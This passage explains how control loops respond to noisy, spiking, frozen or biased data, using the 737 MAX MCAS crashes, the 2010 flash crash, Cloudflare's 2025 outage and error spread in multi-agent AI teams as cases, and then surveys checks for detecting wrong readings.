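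$$V = (1-g)^2 V + g^2\sigma^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad V = \frac{g}{2-g}\,\sigma^2$$

A controller that removes a tenth of the measured error per cycle lets through 23 percent of the noise (measured as a standard deviation). One that removes half the error lets through 58 percent, and one that removes all of it lets through all of the noise. But the controller that removes a tenth needs about seven cycles to halve a real error.

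Noise does more damage in loops that respond to a rate of change. If a car calculated the speed difference by subtracting two distance readings taken 0.1 seconds apart, each with a random error of 1 metre, the result would typically be wrong by 14 metres per second. With the gain of 0.5 used earlier, that error alone would trigger random commands to brake or accelerate at about 7 metres per second squared, roughly as hard as an emergency stop. Radars avoid the subtraction by measuring speed directly from the echo's frequency shift.

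A spike is one badly wrong reading followed by correct ones. Suppose the cruise control's radar mistakes an overhead sign for the car ahead and gives a distance of 20 metres instead of 46 for one cycle of 0.1 seconds. The commanded braking jumps from 1.4 to 4.0 metres per second squared, but only for that cycle, so the car loses an extra 0.26 metres per second and soon regains it. The same reading could do far more harm if it triggered an action that continues by itself. An emergency brake that stays on for a second at 8 metres per second squared would slow the car by 8 metres per second, with other cars close behind. A loop can undo the effect of a spike only if the action is small and reversible, so one bad reading can do lasting damage if it triggers a share order or a missile launch.

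### Frozen values

A frozen sensor keeps repeating its last value. Its readings look clean, with no noise or jumps, but they become more out of date every second. The loop is no longer closed, because the system's actions no longer change the readings.

If the cruise control's radar data freeze at 46 metres and 28 metres per second while the car's own speedometer still works, the rule gives zero acceleration at 27.8 metres per second. The car settles at that speed, which looks like ordinary driving, and would hold it even if the car ahead stopped. A reading that freezes exactly on target is harder still to notice, because the controller makes no correction and the display shows no error. People may notice sooner if the reading freezes slightly off target. If the air conditioner has integral action and its thermometer sticks at 19.9 degrees, it adds more and more heat until it reaches full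 power, and somebody will feel that the room is hot.

### Processes that are unstable by nature

Every fault described so far is more serious when the process itself makes errors grow, and switching the controller off is no longer a safe response. A balanced pole falls over without control, whereas a room with a broken air conditioner only drifts towards the outside temperature and stops there.

Take a process in which an error $x$ grows at a rate of $a$ per second if nothing corrects it, and a controller that pushes back at $k$ times the measured error:

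$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a x - k(x + b)$$

The controller works only if $k$ is greater than $a$. The process then settles with an error of $k/(k-a)$ times the bias, which is always larger than the bias itself. For the metre-long pole in the previous section, whose growth rate $a$ is 3.1 per second, a gain of 6.2 gives an error twice the bias, and a gain of 31 gives an error about 11 percent larger than the bias. Higher gain therefore reduces the effect of bias here, whereas it increased the effect in the room. But high gain requires fresh data, and with this simple rule no gain works once the delay exceeds $1/a$, or 0.32 seconds.

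If the reading freezes, the error doubles every 0.22 seconds. Every motor has a maximum push, and once the error is so large that $ax$ exceeds that maximum, the controller cannot correct it, even if every later reading is perfect. A spike or a short freeze can make the error that large.

Accumulated errors can also put a system in a state it can't recover from, even if the process isn't inherently unstable. This happened in two Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

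### Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about eleven minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The most detailed account is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

The error began in a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the aeroplane. If this angle gets too large, the wings lose lift and the aeroplane stalls. The 737 MAX has one of these sensors on each side of the nose. Each sensor has a small vane that turns with the airflow and two devices, called resolvers, that measure how far the vane has turned.

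According to the report, quoted by the pilot Albright (2019), a workshop in Florida had repaired the left sensor in 2017, and an engineer fitted it in Denpasar the day before the accident. From then on, it read about 21 degrees higher than the right sensor. At one moment during the accident flight, the left sensor read 18 degrees and the right one −3.

Investigators found a possible cause of the bias. One of the workshop's test instruments had a "relative" setting that subtracts a fixed angle from every reading. By leaving the instrument on that setting, they gave both resolvers in a sample sensor a bias of 25 degrees, and the sensor still passed every test the repair manual required. This shows that the mistake was possible but doesn't prove that it happened. Nobody could check the original sensor because searchers never identified any piece of it in the wreckage.

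A check after installation should have caught the fault. When Boeing and US investigators fitted a sensor with a known bias of about 33 degrees, the check showed −31.9 degrees instead of a value within 5 degrees of zero. The engineer in Denpasar said his check had been satisfactory, but he hadn't recorded the values, and the photographs he supplied as evidence showed another aeroplane.

### How MCAS used the reading

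The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was software that pushed the nose down when the angle of attack was high. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. MCAS worked by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots set the stabiliser's angle, called the trim, so that the aeroplane flies steadily without them pushing or pulling on the control column. If the trim is wrong, they have to hold the nose in place by force.

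MCAS could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted. If the measured angle of attack then exceeded a threshold, MCAS turned the stabiliser to lower the nose, by an amount that depended on the measured angle and the speed. When the angle fell below a reset threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but doing so also reset MCAS, and it acted again if the measured angle was still high five seconds later.

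Only one of the two flight control computers ran MCAS on any flight, and it used the sensor on its own side. The Los Angeles Times article *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the investigators told the victims' families MCAS relied too much on a single sensor. MCAS lacked the safeguard of comparing the two sensors, which a later section covers.

With a constant bias of 21 degrees, the true angle would have had to fall 21 degrees below the reset threshold before MCAS moved the stabiliser back. In practice, the measured angle stayed high whatever MCAS did. MCAS was a switch with a threshold rather than a proportional controller, so the share $K/(1+K)$ doesn't apply to it. It behaved more like integral action, because the stabiliser holds its position and each movement adds to the last.

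On earlier 737s, pulling the column back cuts off any trim movement that would lower the nose. MCAS had to lower the nose while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled that cut-off while MCAS was active.

### Twenty-six movements

Soon after take-off, when the crew first retracted the flaps, the stabiliser moved nose-down for about 10 seconds, and the cockpit trim indicator fell from 6.1 units to 3.8 (lower numbers mean more nose-down). The captain trimmed the nose back up. After a second automatic movement, the crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, then retracted them again. KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands, about one every 15 seconds, and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots between then and the end of the recording, about six and a half minutes later.

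According to the report's log, the first 21 of these commands lasted about 96 seconds in total. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.81 degrees in three seconds, so 96 seconds adds up to roughly 26 degrees, more than the stabiliser's entire range of about 17 degrees. Boeing had limited MCAS to 2.5 degrees at low speed, but that limit applied to each activation. Every use of the trim switches started a new activation, so the total had no limit.

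For more than five minutes, the captain reversed nearly all of it. The indicator read 6.2 units after his first correction and 5.4 after the first officer took over and made one correction. The events that followed took less than a minute.

| Time (UTC) | Automatic nose-down trim | Trim indicator afterwards | First officer's nose-up trim | Pull on his column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | 3.4 | 1 s | not given |
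| 23:31:15 | 3 s | 2.9 | 1 s, then 4 s | 65 lb |
| 23:31:27 | 8 s | 1.3 | 2 s | 82 lb |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | 0.3 | 2 s | 93 lb |
| 23:31:53 | until the recording ended | not given | none | not given |

None of these movements was longer than the 10-second one the captain had dealt with nine minutes earlier, but the crew was no longer fully reversing them. The first four rows contain 23 seconds of nose-down trim and only 10 seconds of nose-up trim. The force needed to hold the nose up increased with each movement and eventually reached 103 pounds (47 kilograms), by which time the crew could not maintain altitude. Certification rules allow 75 pounds for a short pull with both hands and 10 pounds for a long one.

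Simulator trials after the accident support the view that the danger came from MCAS activating repeatedly. The aeroplane remained controllable as long as the pilots countered MCAS with the trim switches. After one uncorrected activation, holding the column took significant force, and after two full ones, a participant called it "too heavy". The crew of the aeroplane's previous flight had the same faulty sensor and automatic movements. They switched off the electric trim, turned the trim wheel by hand and landed in Jakarta.

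A task that is easy once can be hard to repeat 26 times without a lapse, so it doesn't follow that the accident was simply a failure to keep correcting. If a crew had a 5 percent chance (an invented figure) of undercorrecting each movement, independent of the others, the chance of at least one lapse in 26 would be about 74 percent. A single lapse may not be fatal, but it leaves the aeroplane harder to hold when the next movement begins. A later section covers how pilots responded and what Boeing assumed they would do.

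### What Boeing assessed

Boeing first assessed the danger of a false MCAS activation in 2012, when MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 it raised that limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed and kept it at about 0.65 degrees at high speed. The danger rating stayed at "major", two levels below "catastrophic". KNKT's report is inconsistent about how Boeing tested the larger movement. According to one passage, Boeing evaluated the low-speed limit in a simulator and rated it minor, but according to the report's analysis, nobody simulated the full 2.5 degrees.

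The report is clearer about repeated false activations. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed them and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would trim each one out completely. They were right if that assumption held, since every activation would start from the same trim setting and nothing would accumulate. But the assessment did not account for corrections that fell slightly short.

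Because the rating was only "major", the rules also didn't require Boeing to trace what the failure of each single component would do. KNKT believes such an analysis could have identified the danger of relying on one sensor. The simulator tests moved the stabiliser directly instead of feeding MCAS a false angle, so they left out the other effects of a bad sensor. On flight 610, the same bias produced a false stall warning that shook the captain's column for most of the flight. The bias also made his airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's.

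### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX, Flight 302, crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes both accidents using the preliminary reports. Shortly after Flight 302 lifted off, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's, so the error was not a constant bias.

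The cause of the jump is less settled than its effects. The NTSB found that the vane had broken off after hitting a foreign object, most likely a bird, and says that Ethiopia's investigators left the supporting evidence out of their final report. The French investigation authority, BEA (2023), also refers to a rupture of the vane.

After the flaps came up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 9 seconds. The captain partly reversed this, and MCAS acted again about five seconds after he finished. He fully reversed the second movement, but the remainder of the first left the aeroplane out of trim. The crew then apparently switched off the electric trim, which stopped MCAS but left them pulling on the column to stay level. The recorder shows two brief nose-up trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so the electric trim was probably on again. Five seconds after these inputs, MCAS lowered the nose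 once more, and the aeroplane went into its final dive.

The sensor error was almost three times as large as on the Lion Air flight, but the first nose-down movement lasted 9 seconds instead of 10 because the limit on each activation restrained the effect of the larger error. The limit didn't prevent further activations, and far fewer were enough to bring down flight 302 because the crew never fully reversed the first. Ethiopia's final report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause as "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs from MCAS due to a false angle of attack.

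## How does bad data spread between fast systems?

The false readings on the two 737 MAX flights affected only the aeroplanes with the faulty sensors. An error can spread much further when one system's output is another system's input. It can return to the program that caused it, affect many systems that rely on the same source, or reach thousands of machines in a single file.

### A selling program in a loop with its own sales

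On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 5 percent in under five minutes, with no news to explain it, and soon recovered most of the loss. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the SEC, published a joint report on this "flash crash" that September.

Their account begins with a mutual fund company that wanted to protect its shares against a fall. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, it started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

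Selling more when the market is busy is usually sensible, because a busy market tends to have more buyers. But the fund needed to know how many contracts others were willing to buy and keep, and volume is only a rough guide to that. If ten firms pass the same contract along a chain, the volume goes up by ten although only one firm keeps it.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let $V_0$ be the number of contracts per minute that would trade without the program, $S$ the number it sells per minute, and $m$ the number of times each of those contracts changes hands within the minute, counting the program's own sale. The next minute's sales are then

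$$S_{\text{next}} = 0.09\,(V_0 + mS)$$

If $0.09m$ is below 1, sales settle at

$$S = \frac{0.09\,V_0}{1 - 0.09m}$$

If every buyer keeps what she buys, $m$ is 1 and sales settle at 9.9 percent of $V_0$, so the program's own sales hardly speed it up. Sales settle at 16 percent when $m$ is 5 and at 90 percent when $m$ is 10. Once $m$ reaches 12, sales grow every minute until the program finishes or buyers run out. The feedback was therefore dangerous only when other traders resold what they bought.

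The regulators found a lot of reselling. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders (firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly) traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, also argues that this "hot potato" trading sped up the selling program. He puts the program's 75,000 contracts at about 1.5 percent of the day's volume. At the day's average trading pace, the program would have taken more than an hour to sell them under the 9 percent rule, but it finished in about 20 minutes.

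The timeline below combines the regulators' report with prices from Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| about 2:42 | A gradual decline turns steep, and the E-mini loses nearly 5 percent in three and a half minutes |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders exchange more than 27,000 contracts |
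| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1 percent of the number at the start of the day; the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the E-mini stabilises |
| 2:46–2:50 | Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fall from $39.98 to one cent and return to $39.51 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

By the end, very little selling moved the price. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange's owner, said that the E-mini fell 12.75 points, a little over 1 percent, in about half a second on sales of 1,100 contracts. A five-second trading pause then gave buyers time to return (a later section covers such halts).

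The fall reached individual shares through arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price differences between markets. They bought the cheap E-minis and sold shares, or a fund called SPY that tracks the same index. Falling share prices then triggered stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell if a price drops below a set level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40.

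### The dispute over the flash crash

The regulators' first explanation was widely criticized, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, contested it, according to Fortune (2016). Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would make it harder to explain how the fund pushed the price down. But Menkveld and Yueshen used the fund's own trading data in *The Flash Crash*, a separate paper with the same main title, and found that about half of the fund's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

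Menkveld and Yueshen also think that arbitrage between markets broke down, so the fund had to rely on buyers in only one market. In their article for INSEAD Knowledge, they report that the first shares whose prices diverged across exchanges were also the first to crash. They call their evidence for this explanation "suggestive".

High-frequency traders apparently didn't need to do anything unusual. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May and found that these firms' trading pattern didn't change when prices fell. Together with slower intermediaries, they never held a net position of more than about 6,000 contracts, so they couldn't have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The paper isn't independent confirmation of the official account, because the regulators based part of their report on an early version of it and all four authors had worked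 for the CFTC.

In 2015, US authorities named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded from London. Fortune reports that he had used an automated program to place about $200 million of E-mini sell orders that day, more than a fifth of all orders in the period. The program changed the orders thousands of times and then cancelled them. This practice, called spoofing, gives false inputs to any trading program that uses the list of waiting orders to judge how many people want to sell.

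Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. According to the CFTC (2016), he admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, the day of the crash. He admitted gaining at least $12.8 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* page. Manipulating the price that day does not prove that he caused the crash.

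Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin consider it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the flash crash. His orders were far from the current price, and the researchers found little or no relation between orders that far away and later price movements. They found the regulators' explanation consistent with the data. But they can't rule out that some programs reacted to distant orders and drove other traders away, because nobody outside the firms knows how those programs worked.

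They also noticed that reports of SPY trades started arriving later and later at about the time the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports began to be labelled as delayed, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could no longer trust the prices they saw, or the rush of trading may have caused the delay. Aldrich and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

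The most certain part of this account is that higher trading volume made the program sell more, because its rule tied sales to volume. How much of the fall this caused is much less certain, since traders were already nervous about Greek debt and nobody can test what would have happened that afternoon without the program.

### The false tariff headline of 7 April 2025

The fund's program misread a correct number, but a false report can have a similar effect if enough traders rely on it. On the morning of 7 April 2025, US shares were falling for a third straight trading day because of President Trump's new tariffs. A Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett said only that the president would decide what he would decide.

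News organisations later reconstructed what happened next, and their times may be off by a minute or so. At about 10:11, a small account on X posted that, according to Hassett, Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. About two minutes later, a much larger account called Walter Bloomberg, which has no connection with the Bloomberg news agency, posted the same claim. The television channel CNBC soon showed it in a banner, and at about 10:19 Reuters sent out a headline crediting CNBC.

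The S&P 500, which had been down more than 4 percent earlier that morning, was briefly up more than 3 percent. Then the White House called the report fake news, and the index fell back within minutes. It ended the day down 0.2 percent, and Reuters withdrew its story.

CNBC said it had aired unconfirmed information while trying to keep up with the market's movements. If so, rising prices helped put the headline on television, which gave more people a reason to buy.

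A trading program that counted sources would have found that two popular accounts, a television channel and a news agency all agreed. Suppose each of three outlets wrongly reports such a story 1 percent of the time (an invented figure). If they check independently, all three will be wrong together one time in a million. If two of them copy the first, all three will be wrong one time in a hundred, and a program that treated them as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of 10,000. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several supposedly independent inputs wrong together.

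Checking whether the claim was plausible wouldn't have helped much either. Traders were right about how much news of a 90-day pause would be worth, but Trump hadn't announced one yet. Two days later he did, leaving out China, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5 percent.

In an earlier case, at 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Within about three minutes, the companies in the S&P 500 lost roughly $136 billion in market value. They regained it within a few more minutes, after the Associated Press and the White House denied the story. A program that verified the sender would have accepted the message, because it came from a real and normally reliable account. The 2025 claim instead started with an account few people had reason to trust and gained credibility as better-known accounts repeated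 it.

Many people blamed both swings on programs that trade on news. The speed makes that plausible, but people can also trade within a minute or two, and the price movements alone don't show who was trading.

### One file on every machine

Copies of the same software given the same file usually all fail in the same way, whereas traders can disagree about a headline. This happened at Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages and blocks attacks for many websites. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of its outage on 18 November, the day it happened.

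One of Cloudflare's tools estimates whether each visitor to a website is a person or a bot. Its model reads a file listing the traits to look at, called "features". Because attackers change their methods quickly, a database query builds a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends the file to its whole network.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see information about some underlying tables that had been hidden. The new permissions were correct, but the query that built the file looked up a table's columns by the table's name without specifying the database. It now also returned columns from the newly visible tables, which filled the file with duplicates.

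The software that read the file had room for 200 features, and about 60 were in use. When a file with more than 200 arrived, the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software crashed, and visitors saw error pages. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120, so either more features were duplicated or one of the figures is imprecise.) The older version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots also blocked people. The crash did more damage than the wrong scores, but it was easier to notice.

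Cloudflare took about three hours to notice the problem, identify its cause and restore most traffic. The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and an automatic test detected them three minutes later. Staff took another 126 minutes, until 13:37, to become confident that the file was to blame. They then took 53 minutes to stop the bad files and send out a good one, which restored most traffic by 14:30. Over those three hours, the system could have built about 36 new files.

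Staff took so long to understand the fault partly because it kept disappearing. Engineers were updating the database gradually, so at first a query produced a bad file only if it ran on an updated part. The network failed, recovered five minutes later, then failed again. Staff suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down at the same time. The failures became continuous only when every part of the database was producing bad files.

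Cloudflare doesn't say outright why nobody had built stronger checks for this file, but its list of remedies suggests that the company trusted the file because it came from its own database. Cloudflare promised to check configuration files that it generates itself "in the same way we would for user-generated input". Programmers normally write software to check what customers send, because customers make mistakes and some are hostile. For this file, they had assumed that the database query would return only the columns they expected. The limit of 200 did detect the bad file, but the newer software couldn't keep running after the check failed, for example by keeping the previous file. According to ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December.

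The security company CrowdStrike checked its faulty update of 19 July 2024, but the checking program had a bug. The update used 21 input fields, while the software on customers' computers supplied only 20, so the software tried to read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had affected about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Cloudflare could repair its network by sending out a good file, but many of CrowdStrike's customers had to repair computers by hand because the machines crashed again before they could download anything. In both cases, the update went to machines everywhere before anyone had seen it work on a few (a later section covers staged releases).

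### AI agents that pass results to one another

AI agents often work in teams, so one agent's mistaken answer can become another's input. The best-known measurements of this come from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent** agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them.
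- **Centralised** agents report to a coordinating agent, which hands out the work and reviews the results.
- **Decentralised** agents debate with one another until they agree.
- **Hybrid** teams have a coordinator and also let the agents talk among themselves.

They tested these arrangements with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and planning in the game Minecraft. That made 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

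They report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra computing work came from failures of coordination, based on the text the agents produced while working. Independent teams could not have given 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent, because a single agent failed at least 37 percent of the tasks, on average, in each of the four sets for which they give detailed success rates. Even a team that failed every task would have failed at most 2.7 times as often.

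Kim and colleagues give a much smaller factor for wrong answers, about 1.1 to 1.3 on average, but it varies widely between tasks. The table divides each team's failure rate by the single agent's, with both rates calculated from average success rates, so a number below 1 means the team made fewer errors.

| Task | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
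| Web research | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Office tasks | 1.19 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Minecraft planning | 1.92 | 1.66 | 1.55 |

Centralised teams made fewer errors than independent ones on all four, which fits the idea that a coordinator catches mistakes. But decentralised teams, which have no coordinator, made even fewer errors on three of them. In financial analysis, even agents that never checked each other's work made fewer errors than a single agent, because they could research different parts of a question at the same time.

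The teams also had to divide a fixed amount of computing, so each agent could do less work than an agent working alone. Some of the extra errors in Minecraft may come from this rather than from agents passing on mistakes. The two sets of programming tasks used only 20 problems each. Even the newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now at least a year old, although the paper reports that the same arrangements tended to do best on newer models not in the original experiment. A fast system also may not have time for checking, since centralised teams had a coordination overhead of 285 percent relative to a single agent, compared with 58 percent for independent teams.

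*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a coordinator to help. Suppose $n$ agents each handle one part of a job, each makes an error with probability $p$, and the job fails if any error survives. If a coordinator catches each error with probability $d$, and the errors are independent, the chance of failure is

$$1 - \bigl(1 - p(1-d)\bigr)^n$$

If five agents each have a 5 percent error rate, the job fails 23 percent of the time without a coordinator, 4.5 times as often as a single part. A coordinator that catches three quarters of the errors cuts this to about 6 percent. The paper compares its bound with figures of 17.2 and 4.4, but those measure extra work, so they can't confirm a formula about failures. The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful when every agent runs on the same model. A coordinator built on that model may make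 the same mistakes as the agents it reviews, and so miss them.

*Biological Motifs* treats errors as things that stay where they are until someone combines the results. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) instead models them as an infection that passes between agents in rounds. In each round, an agent drops an error with probability $\delta$ and passes it along each link with probability $\beta$. An error that starts small will spread if

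$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

where $\rho(A)$ measures how well connected the team is. If every agent has links to $k$ others, it is simply $k$. With a 20 percent chance of dropping the error and a 10 percent chance of passing it along each link, an error dies out when each agent talks to one other but spreads when each talks to three.

In the paper's experiments, errors quickly reached the whole team when the agents communicated through a central hub, and built up more slowly in decentralised teams. Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams contain errors better than independent ones. Both findings may be right, because the papers use different comparisons and a hub can both filter errors and distribute them. If the hub reviews what the agents send, it can stop a mistake before other agents rely on it. But if it accepts the mistake, or makes one of its own, it sends it to every agent,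 much as Cloudflare's network delivered the bad file to every machine.

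## How can a machine tell that its information is wrong?

A coordinating agent that reviews the work of others, a flight computer, or a program that loads configuration files can stop a mistake only if it can recognise it. The simplest checks need only the current reading. Stronger ones also need the previous reading, a clock, a second source, or a model that predicts the next reading.

### Checks on a single source

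A range check rejects values that can't be true, such as a distance of −3 metres. It takes almost no computation, but limits wide enough to accept every correct value also accept many wrong ones. A hypothetical limit of 40 degrees on the angle of attack would have caught the reading of 74.5 degrees on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. It would have accepted the reading of 18 degrees on the Lion Air flight, because an aeroplane close to a stall can reach that angle.

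A rate-of-change check compares each reading with the one before. In an earlier example, a radar measured the distance to an overhead sign instead of the car ahead, and the reading dropped from 46 metres to 20 in 0.1 seconds. That would mean a closing speed of 260 metres per second, so a program tracking one particular car could safely discard the reading. But the distance to whatever is ahead drops just as abruptly when another car cuts in, and a cruise control has to respond to that.

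A frozen sensor passes both checks, because its value is plausible and never jumps. A machine can detect this by looking for too little change. Suppose a radar has a random error of 1 metre and rounds its readings to the nearest 0.1 metre. If the true distance stays the same, two successive readings match about 3 percent of the time, but five in a row match only about once in a million. Five identical readings are therefore good evidence of a frozen sensor. This test doesn't work for a thermometer that rounds to whole degrees, which can correctly show 20 all afternoon.

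A system needs a timestamp from the source to work out how old a reading is. The receiver subtracts the timestamp from its own clock and discards the reading if the difference is too large. If the two clocks disagree by 50 milliseconds, the calculated age is wrong by that much. A database that updates the timestamp whenever someone copies a record would also make a ten-year-old label look new.

### Two sensors, three sensors and a shared cause

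A second sensor can show that a plausible reading is wrong. On Lion Air flight 610, the left sensor read 18 degrees and the right one read −3, so comparing them would have revealed the fault. But two conflicting readings don't indicate which sensor is wrong, so a system with only two sensors can stop relying on both but can't tell which one to keep using.

With three sensors, a system can use the median, the middle value. If they read 2.3, 2.3 and 50.6 degrees, the wrong reading raises the average to 18.4 but leaves the median at 2.3.

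If each of three sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong during a flight, independently of the others, the chance that at least two go wrong is about 3 in a million. If a common cause, such as ice or a mistake in the workshop, also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making them all go wrong together, the total rises to about 103 in a million. Using five sensors would almost eliminate the risk from independent failures, but the 100 in a million from the common cause would remain.

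Voting can make a common-cause failure worse, because two sensors that are wrong in the same way outvote the one that is right. Sensors of different kinds share fewer causes of failure. Fog, for example, ruins a camera's picture but hardly affects a radar. Different kinds of sensor may still share a power supply, a clock or a map.

### Comparing a reading with a prediction

If a system has a model of how things change, it can predict each reading before it arrives and measure how surprising the real one is. A surprise of 2 metres means little if readings normally vary by 3 metres, and a great deal if they vary by 10 centimetres. The test therefore divides the squared surprise by its expected variance:

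$$d^2 = \frac{(z - \hat{z})^2}{P + R}$$

Here $z$ is the reading, $\hat{z}$ the prediction, $P$ the variance of the prediction's error and $R$ the variance of the sensor's random error. The system rejects the reading if $d^2$ exceeds a threshold. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 9 rejects about 1 correct reading in 370, and a threshold of 15.1 rejects 1 in 10,000.

Suppose a car's last estimate of the distance ahead was 46 metres, shrinking at 2 metres per second. A tenth of a second later, it predicts 45.8 metres. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and the radar reading has a standard deviation of 1 metre, the expected variance of their difference is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. A reading of 47.5 metres is 1.7 metres off, so $d^2$ is 2.3 and the system accepts it. The overhead sign at 20 metres is 25.8 metres off, which gives a $d^2$ of about 530. With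 the threshold at 15.1, the system rejects any reading more than about 4.3 metres from the prediction.

After accepting a reading, the system moves its estimate part of the way towards it. With the variances above, the best fraction is $P/(P+R)$, or one fifth. This lets a slow drift go undetected. Suppose both cars hold a steady speed 46 metres apart, and the radar's error grows by 0.1 metres with every reading. The surprise grows until a fifth of it equals the 0.1 metres added per reading. It then stays at 0.5 metres, which adds only 0.2 to $d^2$. After 100 readings, or ten seconds, the radar is wrong by 10 metres and the estimate by 9.6. A sudden jump of 10 metres would have given a $d^2$ of 80.

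The drift can still be detected, because the surprises no longer average zero. If the system also tests their average, it will detect this drift after about 76 readings, when the error is nearly 8 metres. A drift half as fast takes about four times as long to detect, by which time the error is twice as large. If the tracking software also estimates speed from the distances, it will treat the drift as real movement and the surprises will disappear. The system then has to compare its estimate with independent information, such as the radar's direct measurement of speed.

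The test can also reject correct readings. When a car cuts in at 20 metres, the first correct reading fails the test, and so will the next if the system keeps predicting 46 metres. The usual solution is to increase $P$ for as long as the system has no accepted reading, which makes the test more lenient. Any such rule has to set how long the system may keep rejecting a sensor's readings.

### What speed does to false alarms

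A check with a false-alarm chance of 1 in 10,000 would raise a false alarm about every 27 years if someone ran it once a day. If a machine runs the check 50 times a second, there will be a false alarm every 200 seconds on average, or 18 an hour. If the sensor fails once in 10,000 hours, there will be about 180,000 false alarms for each real failure.

An engineer can raise the threshold. To get one false alarm in 10,000 hours at this speed, each check needs a false-alarm chance of about 1 in 1.8 billion. If errors are normally distributed, the check must reject only surprises larger than 6.2 standard deviations, instead of 3.9. The smallest error it can catch is then about 60 percent larger. Real sensors tend to produce extreme errors more often than a normal distribution would, so even this estimate is optimistic.

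Another option is to require three failures in a row before raising an alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of three in a row is one in a trillion, so a false alarm occurs about once every 630 years. Waiting for two more checks delays the alarm by 40 milliseconds.

But whatever disturbs one reading often disturbs the next. Suppose false failures still begin every 200 seconds, and after each failure the next check also fails half the time. A quarter of them will then last for at least three checks, so a false alarm comes every 800 seconds instead of every 630 years. A metal bridge could cause this kind of error in a vehicle's radar, because it reflects the signal for as long as it is in view.

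### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet suddenly pitched nose-down, throwing almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The flight computers had acted on false data from one of three measuring units, even though they compared all three 25 times a second. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, explains how the false data got through.

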